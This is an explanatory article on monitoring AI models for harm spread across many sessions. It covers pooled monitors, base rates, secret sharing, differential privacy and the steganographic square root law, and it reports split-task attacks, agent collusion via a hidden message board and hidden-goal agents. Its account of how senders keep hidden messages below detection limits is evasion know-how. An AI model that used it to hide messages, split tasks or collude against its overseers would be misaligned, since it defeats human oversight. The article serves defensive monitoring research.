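# Can monitors detect information spread across many separate model outputs?

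## Monitors, transcripts and four ways to spread information

Companies that run AI models check what those models write and do, looking for customers who misuse a model and for models that misbehave on their own. A monitor is a person, an ordinary program or a second AI model that reads outputs and decides whether to raise an alarm. An output is anything a model produces that others can read, such as a message, document, file or command.

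Most monitors judge each run of a model separately, using only the record of that run. This works when a single record contains the evidence of harm, but the evidence can also be spread across many. A hacker can split a job across twenty conversations, none of which looks like hacking, so a monitor that checks them one at a time has no reason to flag any of them. It is still an open question how much more a monitor catches when it reads many records together. Part of the answer comes from statistics that researchers worked out for photographs twenty years ago, and part from recent experiments on AI agents.

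### What a monitor reads

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe a loop in which the model reads the conversation so far and emits either text or a tool call, such as a request to run a command or send an email. The tool's result is added to the end of the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation again. A session is one run of an agent, with its own context. A second session with the same model starts with no knowledge of the first unless a file, a database or a person carries text across. The record of a session is its transcript. Papers also call a session an "episode" and a transcript a "trace".

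Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by which part of the transcript it covers, how often it evaluates that part, and how it computes a suspicion score. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent people.

A monitor may see only an agent's final text, or its tool calls as well. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that too. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compares monitors with and without the reasoning. The reasoning helped when it mentioned a hidden task that the agent's tool calls did not reveal. The paper's main tests still leave the reasoning out, because it is not always available and does not always reflect what drives the model.

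A monitor can also read a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that their best probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor with similar accuracy. Google now runs such probes on user-facing versions of Gemini to catch misuse for cyberattacks.

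Probes on a model's activations can detect things that no reader of the text could. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. Without the written reasoning, the two sets of transcripts looked alike, but a probe still told them apart almost perfectly. However, activations can probably reveal only what the model in that session has some grasp of. If a session received only one innocuous piece of a job and no information about the rest, its activations may contain none either.

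### One transcript or many

A per-transcript monitor judges each transcript without access to any other. A pooled monitor judges many transcripts or outputs together. Papers also call pooled monitors "cross-context" or "stateful", but some papers use "stateful" for a monitor that only remembers the earlier part of the same conversation.

The term "pooled" comes from *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker's 2006 paper about detecting secret messages in large collections of pictures. Ker scores each picture separately and then combines the scores, for instance by averaging them. This suits a collection in which many items carry a faint trace of the same thing, but it can't detect items that look harmless separately and are incriminating only when seen together, because if every score is zero, the average is zero too.

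For such items the monitor has to compare contents. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) presents Meerkat, a system that groups similar transcripts and then has an AI agent search the groups for transcripts that together break a rule. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that adds up suspicion scores within each group of related requests, across user accounts. When the sum gets high enough, a language model reads the group's most suspicious entries together.

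Stein and colleagues also supply the vocabulary for an exact definition. Take a collection of transcripts and a safety rule. A witness set $W$ is a group of transcripts from the collection whose combined evidence shows that someone broke the rule. A single damning transcript would count as a witness set of one, and a per-transcript monitor can handle that. Information is *spread across outputs* when $W$ has several members and none of them is enough alone. With $f$ for a monitor's suspicion score and $\theta$ for its threshold, this means

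$$f(W) \ge \theta, \quad \text{while} \quad f(\{t\}) < \theta \ \text{ for every transcript } t \text{ in } W.$$

Information is spread across a set of transcripts when the set reveals something that no single transcript reveals well enough to raise an alarm. Each transcript may carry a little evidence or none. The definition also depends on the monitor. A monitor that reads only tool calls may need many transcripts to detect a pattern that is plain in a single transcript to one that also reads the reasoning.

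### Four cases, and two that resemble them

The most familiar case is a task split into parts. In November 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described a spying campaign whose operators broke their attacks into small, innocent-looking tasks, which Claude carried out without being told their full purpose. Brown and colleagues note that the campaign had thirty targets worldwide and that Anthropic identified it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Pramod and colleagues formalize this kind of attack as a harmful goal $h$ split into a series of requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that together achieve $h$, though no single $q_i$ does.

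A hidden message can leave a trace in each of many outputs. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, and steganalysis is the detection of such messages, usually without decoding them. Ker imagines a criminal with a hard disk full of holiday pictures who hides a little of a secret in each of a selection of them, believing this is safer than filling a few to capacity. The police want to know whether any of the pictures contain hidden data. A monitor checking a model's emails or reports faces much the same problem.

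Separate agents may also coordinate. This is called collusion when they pursue a goal that the people responsible for them did not allow. One transcript may show an agent posting a note, and another may show a different agent acting on it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines one such case, in which OpenAI agents coordinated a hack through an unsanctioned message board in 2026.

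In the last case, a whole dataset carries a trait. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a "student" model that picked up a "teacher" model's preference for owls after training only on number sequences from the teacher. This case does not quite fit the definition, because training on the numbers brings out the trait, and a pooled monitor that only reads them all may find nothing odd.

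These cases differ in who, if anyone, is hiding something. When a task is split into parts, a human user is usually behind it, and the model may not know what it is helping with. In collusion, the agents themselves may be hiding something. A dataset can pass on a trait without anyone intending it.

Two other situations look similar but are easier for a per-transcript monitor, at least in principle. One is a long conversation that gradually turns harmful. In an example from Pramod and colleagues, an agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The user has split the task into parts, but they are all in one transcript, so a monitor that reads the whole conversation has all the evidence. Brown and colleagues tested the same monitor on cybersecurity attacks split within one conversation and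 on attacks split across separate sessions. At modest false-positive rates, it caught essentially all of the attacks within one conversation but only about 20% of those across separate sessions.

The other is a single output that contains a complete hidden message. A monitor may well miss the message, but it would then need a better detector rather than a second output to read.

### Recall, false positives and AUROC

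Recall is the share of real cases that a monitor catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Some papers report the miss rate (1 minus recall) instead of recall, including *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors built from language models. Neither recall nor the false-positive rate means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall.

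Both numbers change with the threshold. A measure called AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random real case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested monitors on SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which some agents get a hidden second task along with their ordinary one. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, and the best monitor that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977.

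A weakness of AUROC for this kind of work is that it covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag a third of all customers, which no company could accept. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* therefore relies mainly on partial AUROC, which concentrates on low false-positive rates. Pramod and colleagues report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%. Ker instead set the threshold so that the detector missed half of the guilty, then reported how often it accused the innocent. He argued that this second rate indicates how sure the investigator can be of having the right person.

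Recall and false-positive rates for pooled monitors can be percentages of different things. Brown and colleagues treat a whole campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, but they count false positives by conversation. A recall of 80% would then be a share of campaigns, while a false-positive rate of 2% would be a share of conversations.

### Why most alarms are false

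Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor flags 80 of the harmful sessions and 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the 10,079 alarms are real.

The share of alarms that are real is the monitor's precision. If $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are harmful, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

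$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

When harm gets rarer, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, but precision falls sharply. This is easy to miss in published results because test sets usually contain far more bad cases than real traffic does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives an example from its own detector, which had a precision of at least 0.97 on a test set in which 87% of the runs were failures. At a recall of 63% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the same detector would have a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs failed, and 0.06 if 1% did.

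For half of the company's alarms to be real, with recall still at 80%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or 1 harmless session in 12,500. That would be hard even for a good monitor, and a monitor with 80% recall at a 1% false-positive rate is already good. If the scores of harmless and harmful sessions follow two bell curves of equal width, the centres of the curves must be about 3.2 standard deviations apart to achieve those rates. This corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.987, the same as the best probe on SHADE-Arena.

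Spreading information across outputs leaves only a weak signal, or none, in each harmful transcript. If the signal is weak enough that the centres lie half a standard deviation apart, the AUROC is 0.64. At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor then catches 3 of the 100 harmful sessions and still raises 9,999 false alarms. To catch 80, it has to flag 63% of all harmless sessions, or about 634,000. No threshold avoids this trade-off between missed harmful sessions and false alarms.

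Treating an account as suspect whenever it sets off the per-transcript monitor once doesn't help either. At a 1% false-positive rate, with independent errors across sessions, 63% of harmless accounts with 100 sessions would set it off at least once. Ker described the same problem with the hard disk, where police who test every picture will get plenty of positives even if the owner has hidden nothing. He argued that a single picture almost never holds enough evidence to bring false positives down to 1 in 100,000, so the investigator has to combine the readings from all the pictures into one verdict on the collection.

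## Why harmless-looking parts can make a harmful whole

Ker's investigator can combine readings from many pictures because each picture holds a little evidence. Sometimes the parts hold none, and then a better per-transcript monitor doesn't help, because no single transcript contains anything for it to find. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A monitor's verdict can depend only on what the monitor sees.
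2. Some information is absent from every part of a set but present in the whole.
3. A per-transcript monitor sees one part at a time.

When the evidence of harm is information of this kind, a per-transcript monitor therefore does no better than guessing.

A monitor that reads transcripts one at a time can only guess if individual transcripts from harmful jobs follow the same statistical pattern as those from harmless jobs. Whatever rule it uses, it flags the same share of both, so its recall equals its false-positive rate and its AUROC is 0.5. For example, if it flags 1% of harmless transcripts, it catches 1% of the harmful ones.

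A per-transcript monitor sees one part at a time, so its verdict on each part can depend only on that part and what the monitor knew beforehand. Surprisingly, the parts together can contain information that is absent from each one, and there is a proof of this in cryptography.

### A secret split in two

Secret sharing is a way to split a secret into pieces, called shares, so that too few of them reveal nothing. The simplest case splits one bit, a 0 or a 1, into two shares. Let 1 mean that a job is harmful and 0 that it is harmless. The first share is a fair coin flip, written as 0 or 1. The second share combines the coin flip with the secret by exclusive-or, an operation that gives 0 when two bits match and 1 when they differ. If the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1, there are four equally likely cases:

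| Secret | First share (coin flip) | Second share | Do the shares match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

A monitor that sees only the first share sees a coin flip, which is unrelated to the secret. The second share depends on the secret, but it is just as uninformative alone. If it is 1, the secret could be 0 (and the coin 1) or 1 (and the coin 0), and both are equally likely. The two possible secrets are also equally likely if it is 0. A monitor that sees both shares can find the secret just by checking whether they match.

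In information theory, the information that one thing carries about another is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty, measured in bits. At the start, the monitor has 1 bit of uncertainty about the secret $S$. After seeing either share, $A$ or $B$, it still has 1 bit. After seeing both it has none. In symbols,

$$I(S;A) = 0, \qquad I(S;B) = 0, \qquad I(S;A,B) = 1.$$

Reading one share tells a monitor nothing about whether a job is harmful, even if the monitor has more computing power or a more capable model. This is true however rare harm is. If 1 job in 10,000 is harmful, the chance that a given job is harmful is still 1 in 10,000 after the monitor has read one share.

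The proof covers a verdict on one transcript, but not a combination of verdicts. Suppose a monitor flags every share equal to 1. The table shows that a harmful pair then always produces exactly one flag, while a harmless pair produces none or two. A single flag gives no information about the secret, but anyone who counts the flags for a pair learns it. Counting flags is already a form of pooled monitoring, and it requires knowing which two transcripts belong together.

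*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives a scheme for splitting a secret into any number of shares. It starts with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet, but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, this takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir's scheme uses arithmetic instead of locks. Whoever splits the secret chooses the number of shares, $n$, and a threshold, $k$. Any $k$ shares recover the secret, but $k-1$ shares reveal nothing about it.

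To split a secret number with a threshold of three, a person picks a random parabola whose height at zero equals the secret. Each share is the parabola's height at some other point. Three shares give the secret because three points fix a parabola. Two shares leave all possible secrets equally likely, because for every possible height at zero, exactly one parabola passes through it and the two known points. Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, which makes "equally likely" exactly true. A threshold of $k$ uses a polynomial of degree $k-1$ in place of the parabola. *Shamir's Secret Sharing*, teaching notes from TU Berlin, states that fewer than the threshold number of shares carry zero information about the secret.

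A threshold also defeats some monitors that pool outputs. If it takes ten shares to recover the secret, a monitor that reads nine gets no information about it. Shamir points out that shares from two separate splittings of the same secret cannot be combined to recover it, so a monitor that groups the wrong shares together gets no information either.

### The mosaic problem

People rarely split real information so cleanly. Officials who keep state secrets have long dealt with a messier version, which they call the mosaic problem. In *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit appeals court recounted a test named Operation Mosaic, which the FBI's director described in 1982. He was worried about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. He wrote that innocuous-looking files released at different times could together expose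 the bureau's sources and investigations.

The US government's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship "not otherwise revealed in the individual items". Taken literally, this describes something like secret sharing, where the parts reveal the secret only when they are combined.

Officials argue about a different kind of example. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on secrecy rules first published as an article in 1992, gives a hypothetical in which the location of one American missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 are classified. It is unclear whether a list of 23 silos, or 498, should be classified. Each location reveals a small part of the secret, so there is no threshold at which the list suddenly becomes revealing.

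The order of items in a set can also reveal information. In a 1978 case from the same chapter, a court let the National Security Council withhold a dated list of its policy studies, including those with unclassified titles. The sequence seems to have mattered, since the court left open the possibility of a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. A monitor that reads transcripts separately also misses this kind of information.

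The chapter argues that a compilation of unclassified items should stay unclassified unless the compiler has added something of substance. It relies on what it calls the keystone principle, that nobody can divide classified information entirely into unclassified pieces, because at least one piece must be a keystone that needs protection. The chapter also reasons that since releasing one unclassified item does zero damage, releasing any number of them adds up to zero damage.

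This is mathematically wrong, since each of the two shares in the table reveals nothing, the pair reveals everything, and neither share is a keystone. It is more convincing as a claim about ordinary documents. According to the chapter, when a compilation reveals a secret, somebody has probably misjudged one of the items by overlooking what an expert could infer from it. The chapter recommends judging each item as if its reader were an expert who already knew everything related that the government had released. A reviewer who does this still decides on one item at a time but needs to know the rest of the collection, and so is effectively a pooled monitor.

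The mosaic argument is also easy to overuse. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls it uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but adds that people usually offer it as an argument. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, found that federal agencies asserted it more aggressively after the September 11 attacks. Almost any harmless item could be a piece of something harmful, so that possibility alone doesn't help an agency decide which items to withhold or a monitor decide which transcripts to flag.

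### How small leaks add up

Differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about personal data, puts numbers on small leaks. A publisher adds random noise to each result so that nobody can tell from it whether the database includes a given person's data. A number called ε (epsilon) limits the leak. If $x$ and $x'$ are two databases that differ in one person's record, and $M$ is the noisy procedure that produces the result, then for every set $E$ of possible results

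$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E].$$

At ε = 0.1, swapping one person's real data for junk can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, or about 1.105, so a single release reveals very little about anyone.

The same person's data may go into many releases, however, and the leaks add up. Rules for adding them are called composition theorems. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, a 2010 paper, give two that apply here. Under the basic rule the epsilons simply add, so 100 releases at ε = 0.1 come to at most 10. The advanced rule gives a lower total in return for a small probability δ, which is roughly the chance that the limit fails. For $k$ releases, the total is

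$$\varepsilon' = \sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}\;\varepsilon + k\,\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

With $k = 100$, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.05, for a total of about 6.3. Because epsilon is an exponent, lowering the total from 10 to 6.3 reduces the allowed shift in the odds from a factor of about 22,000 to about 550.

The advanced rule gives a lower total because noise often makes a release suggest the wrong conclusion. One release may make it look slightly more likely that Bob's data are in the database, and the next slightly less likely. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average leak from one release is on the order of ε² rather than ε. The second term in the formula adds up these averages, and the first allows for the chance that the total leak is higher than their sum. Both rules hold even if an adversary picks each question after seeing the answers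 to the earlier ones. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) later established the exact limit by proving a tighter bound and constructing a sequence of releases that reaches it.

*Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the total epsilon to a budget that a system's designer has to divide among the system's parts. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to language models. It proves that a safety guarantee requires limiting the total harmful information that leaks across many answers, and that this limit makes the model less useful.

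The mathematics of differential privacy also applies to monitoring, although privacy researchers want leaks to be small and monitoring requires large ones. Kairouz and colleagues treat differential privacy as a limit on a test in which an observer sees results and must decide which of two databases they came from. A monitor faces the same kind of test when it decides whether a transcript came from a harmful job. If each transcript leaks no more than ε = 0.1, a monitor that judges each transcript separately, with a 1% false-positive rate, can flag at most 1.1% of the transcripts from harmful jobs.

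The composition rules give upper limits, and a real pooled monitor may fall far below them. Suppose each transcript reveals as much as one flip of a coin that lands heads 52.5% of the time if the job is harmful and 47.5% if it is harmless, which matches ε = 0.1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a pooled monitor that counts the heads has a recall of about 9% over 100 transcripts of one job and about 80% over 1,000. These figures assume that the flips are independent and that the monitor knows which transcripts belong to the same job.

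Exclusive-or shares allow no such gradual improvement. A monitor that sees only one share from each pair gets no information about the secrets, even from a million shares. A monitor that sees both shares still has to compare them within each pair, because harmful and harmless pairs contain the same number of 1s on average.

### Three objections

The shares in the proof are random digits, which do not look like ordinary text. A long random string in a customer-service email is somewhat suspicious to a monitor, even though the string alone reveals nothing about the secret. The proof compares a harmful secret with a harmless one, both split into shares. But if only people with something to hide split their messages, finding a share is evidence that the sender is hiding something.

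This objection is fair, but how strong it is depends on how often random-looking strings appear in honest work. Agents that write software handle encryption keys and file checksums all the time, so flagging every such string would produce many false alarms. It also depends on whether steganography can disguise a share as natural text. The objection does not apply to a task split into ordinary requests. However, those requests are not random shares, so the proof does not cover them either, and they probably leak some information.

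Another objection is that something has to split the secret and put it back together, and a monitor may be watching when this happens. Shamir gives the example of a company whose cheques need three executives to sign. Each executive carries a magnetic card holding one share of the signing key. A machine reads three cards, assembles the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Between signatures the machine holds no secret, so Shamir says that nobody needs to protect it against inspection. But someone who inspected it during a signing would find the whole key. Similarly, if one agent hands out the parts of a job or collects the results, its transcript may contain the whole job, and a per-transcript monitor could catch it.

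This works only if the monitor can see the splitting or the collecting. A human user can do both on paper or with another company's model. In the spying campaign Anthropic described, the operators broke up the attacks themselves and gave Claude only the pieces.

Splitting a job into separate requests may still leave a pattern across them. *Classification of Compilations of Information* describes a 1982 court case that was partly about this. A reporter had asked the US Army for the readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units, and an Army regulation listed the ratings of any single unit as unclassified. A district court ordered the Army to release them, reasoning that different people could get the full set anyway by requesting one unit each. The Army replied that it would have uncovered such an attempt at a very early stage. An appeals court sided with the Army, mainly because it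 deferred to the Army's reading of its own rules. The Army may have been right that it would have uncovered the attempt, but only if somebody was comparing the requests. A clerk who handled them one at a time would have noticed nothing, which is an argument for pooled monitoring.

It makes sense to watch the most dangerous actions closely, because harm needs a final act, and a monitor may recognise that act without knowing the plan behind it. To steal files, for example, someone has to move them off the network. But the act may happen somewhere the monitor does not cover. A person who has collected dangerous instructions piece by piece can use them in a workshop with no AI model involved. The act may also look normal. If three dishonest executives sign a cheque with Shamir's machine, the signature is the same as on any other company cheque. Even when the monitor recognises the act, the alarm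 may come too late to prevent the damage.

These replies are weaker when the whole job happens inside one company's systems. If agents split up a task, combine the results and act on them there, at least one transcript may well show the plan or the act. The replies are strongest when a human user does the planning and acts outside those systems.

### Which premise fails most often

The premise that the information is absent from every part is probably the one that fails most often. It holds exactly for secret sharing, but someone has to construct the shares deliberately. A task split into ordinary requests usually leaves traces in them. Someone who asks how to scan a network for weak passwords may be an honest administrator, but such requests are surely more common among attackers than among customers in general. The best evidence comes from government secrecy rather than AI. *Classification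 of Compilations of Information* judges that when a compilation of unclassified items reveals a secret, someone has usually overlooked what one of the items revealed on its own.

A monitor's verdict depends only on what the monitor sees. The assumption that it sees one part at a time fails less often, mainly when a single session splits the task, combines the parts or carries out the final act.

A per-transcript monitor will therefore usually do better than guessing on a task split into parts, but the improvement may be too small to be useful. In the loaded-coin example, guessing would catch 1% of the harmful transcripts and the best possible per-transcript monitor would catch 1.1%, at the same false-positive rate. Small leaks of information are much more useful to a pooled monitor, which can add them up if it can identify which transcripts belong together.

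## How evidence of a hidden message adds up over many outputs

Most hidden messages resemble the loaded coin, because hiding a message in text or pictures usually changes slightly how often certain words or pixel values occur. A pooled monitor can add up these traces over many outputs, and how many it needs depends on how much the sender hides in each one. In an exceptional case, the hiding leaves no trace at all.

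### The prisoners and the warden

The standard illustration of steganography is a puzzle that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They can exchange letters, but the warden reads every letter and allows only those that look innocent. Encryption alone won't help, because scrambled text would reveal that they were plotting, so they have to hide the plan inside a letter that looks ordinary.

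In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000), a monitor called the warden only has to detect that a letter contains something hidden. The cover distribution describes how often each possible letter would occur if nobody hid anything. Letters with hidden messages have a different distribution, and the warden must decide which of the two a given letter came from. The more similar the distributions are, the closer the warden comes to guessing.

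Cachin measures security by how far apart the distributions are, using a quantity called relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $P_C$ for the cover distribution and $P_S$ for the distribution with messages, it is

$$D(P_S \,\|\, P_C) = \sum_x P_S(x)\,\ln\frac{P_S(x)}{P_C(x)}.$$

In words, take an output with a message in it and ask how many times likelier that output is when people hide messages than when they don't. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. (Authors differ on which distribution goes first, but the two versions nearly agree when the distributions are close.)

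Suppose a model normally opens 50% of its emails with "Hi", and hiding messages raises this to 50.7% but changes nothing else. The divergence is then about 0.0001 nats per email.

### From one output to 20,000

If the outputs are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the divergences of the individual outputs add up. A hundred emails at 0.0001 nats each total 0.01 nats. The average leak of order ε² in differential privacy is the same kind of divergence and adds up in the same way.

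The total divergence limits how well any monitor can do, however clever it is. El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, set out the two steps. The best possible detector's advantage, meaning its recall minus its false-positive rate, equals a quantity called the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is never more than the square root of half the divergence. For $n$ independent outputs with divergence $D$ each,

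$$\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{nD}{2}}.$$

At 0.0001 nats per output, the advantage on a single output is at most 0.007. After 100 outputs it is at most about 0.07, so a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate can have a recall of at most about 8%. After 20,000 outputs the bound reaches 1, the largest advantage any monitor can have, so the formula no longer rules out reliable detection.

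A monitor can still fail after 20,000 emails. In the email example, the best a monitor can do is count the emails that open with "Hi". At a 1% false-positive rate, its recall is about 1.4% after 100 emails, a little over a third after 20,000, and 98% after about 100,000. Real outputs are also rarely independent. Two hundred emails that a model wrote from the same template contain much less evidence than two hundred unrelated ones.

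### The square root law

So far the sender has hidden the same amount in every output, but a cautious sender with more outputs would hide less in each. Ker called spreading hidden content across outputs *batch steganography*, which the monitor counters with pooled steganalysis. In his set-up, the sender has $N$ pictures of equal capacity and fills a proportion $B$ of their total capacity. The monitor only tries to determine whether $B$ is zero.

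The answer depends on how the divergence changes when the sender hides less. Suppose that hiding at rate $B$ changes the probability of each possible output $x$ from $P_C(x)$ to $P_C(x)\,(1 + B\,h(x))$, where $h(x)$ is positive for outputs that become more common and negative for those that become rarer. For small $B$, the divergence is approximately

$$D \approx B\sum_x P_C(x)\,h(x) \;+\; \frac{B^2}{2}\sum_x P_C(x)\,h(x)^2.$$

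The first sum is zero because the changes in probability must cancel for the total to stay at 1. Only the $B^2$ term is left, so hiding half as much in each output cuts the divergence per output to a quarter.

Over $N$ outputs, the total divergence is proportional to $N B^2$, while the total message length is proportional to $N B$. To keep the risk of detection fixed as $N$ grows, the sender must keep $N B^2$ constant by reducing $B$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The message length then grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so a sender with four times as many outputs can hide only twice as much.

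The table starts from the earlier example, counts the message in arbitrary units and keeps the monitor's advantage at 0.07 or less throughout:

| Outputs | Units hidden per output | Divergence per output (nats) | Total divergence (nats) | Whole message (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.000025 | 0.01 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

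If a sender keeps hiding one unit per output, the total divergence reaches 1 nat by the ten-thousandth output, a hundred times the total in the table. Pooling outputs therefore works well against a channel in steady use, such as an agent sending regular reports, but badly against one short message, such as a single leaked password. When the message has a fixed length, spreading it over more outputs lowers the total divergence, so a monitor gains nothing by pooling more of them.

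*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) states the law as a theorem about covers that are strings of $n$ random bits, where hiding a message changes the probability that each bit it uses is 1. Some detector becomes arbitrarily accurate if the message's length grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, and every detector becomes nearly useless if it grows more slowly. Ker and two co-authors extended the theorem to covers in which each pixel depends on its neighbour. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) describes the same law for radio, where the sender hides a weak signal in background noise.

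Experiments fit the law only roughly. Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023), in *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*, tested it by enlarging pictures rather than adding more. They used a version of the law with an extra logarithmic factor, by which a picture with four times the pixels can hold a message 2.25 times as long. A detector should then have done equally well on both sizes, but its accuracy was 69% on the small pictures and 62% on the large ones. With a different detector, they had to put a message 3.2 times as long into the large pictures to make detection equally hard. They suspect that the law's assumptions, including independence, did not hold.

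Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2024), in *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation*, found a larger departure for sets of pictures. At a fixed risk of detection, the message that $N$ pictures could carry grew as $N^{0.85}$, up to at least tens of thousands of pictures. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, measured exponents from 0.79 to 0.85 in sets of 16 to 4,096 pictures when sender and monitor used the same detector. At those exponents, four times as many pictures carry about three times the message. They suggest this happens because the detector hardly responds to some pictures, whatever is hidden in them. The exponent generally fell when the monitor used a different detector from the sender's, and this could happen even when the monitor's detector was no better, so a monitor has good reason to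 keep its detector private.

All these exponents are still below 1, so the amount that a sender can safely hide per picture keeps shrinking as the set grows.

### How well pooling works on pictures

Ker tested pooling on 14,000 photographs, using a detector that estimates how full of hidden data each one is. Even if a sender filled photographs completely, a threshold that missed half of them would still flag about 1 in 5,000 photographs with no hidden data.

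Detection was poor with several ways of combining the readings when 10 photographs were filled to 1%, 100 to 0.3% or 1,000 to 0.1%. $N B^2$ is almost the same in all three cases, as the square root law would suggest. Beyond this point, adding a few more photographs made false positives much rarer.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on how it combines scores. Counting the readings above zero is the simplest method, but it ignores their size and so does badly when a few pictures hold most of the message. Averaging uses the sizes, but one very wrong reading can outweigh the rest. Ker's detector made enough large errors for this to be a concern, and he advised building detectors that make fewer. He also tried a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much better a mixture of clean and message-carrying pictures explains the readings than clean pictures alone. It needs much more computation,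 but it looked likely to overtake averaging in large sets.

Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol (2019), in *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG*, asked how much less accurately a monitor detects a hidden message when it doesn't know how the sender spread it. They used 5,000 greyscale photographs to train a detector for single pictures, 2,500 to learn how to combine its scores, and 2,500 for testing. From the last two sets they assembled bags of 2 to 200 pictures. Some bags were clean, and the others contained a message spread in one of six ways, at an average rate of 0.1 bits per image coefficient.

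They then compared four ways to turn a bag's scores into a verdict: the average, the maximum, a classifier trained on examples of all six kinds of spreading, and a classifier that knew which kind the sender had used. They measured error as the average of the false-positive rate and the miss rate, so guessing would score 50%.

The error fell steeply as the bags grew. When the sender's method of spreading the message was known, the error was close to zero for the two most detectable methods in bags of 10 or more pictures, and about zero for even the least detectable methods in bags of 100. On average, the classifier trained on all six methods had an error about 2 percentage points lower than the average or the maximum, and only 0.8 points higher than the classifier used when the method was known.

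These conditions favoured the monitor. The message rate stayed at 0.1 in bags of every size, so the message grew in proportion to the bag, which a sender following the square root law would avoid. The monitor had also trained on the same kind of photographs, hiding method and message rate used in the test. Since every test bag came from the same 2,500 pictures, large bags overlapped heavily. An error near zero here does not establish a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, which Ker thought an investigator needs.

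### When there is nothing to add up

The square root law applies only if hiding a message changes the distribution of outputs. Ker calls a system perfect if outputs with messages have exactly the same distribution as the covers. The divergence is then zero for each output, and the total is still zero over 20,000 outputs or 20 million. Pooling can expose secret shares, but it can't reveal these messages, because a set of outputs with messages looks just like a set without them. The message can also grow in proportion to the number of outputs. *Reliable Deniable Communication* discusses this difference between perfect and imperfect systems.

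 That 2013 paper traces the split to a disagreement about which hiding methods count as realistic.

To hide a message perfectly, the sender must know the cover distribution exactly, or at least have an unlimited supply of covers, and must share a secret key with the receiver. If they shared no key, a monitor could extract the message the same way the receiver does. Ker doubted that anyone knows the exact distribution of real photographs, and asked how anyone could tell that a real system was perfect.

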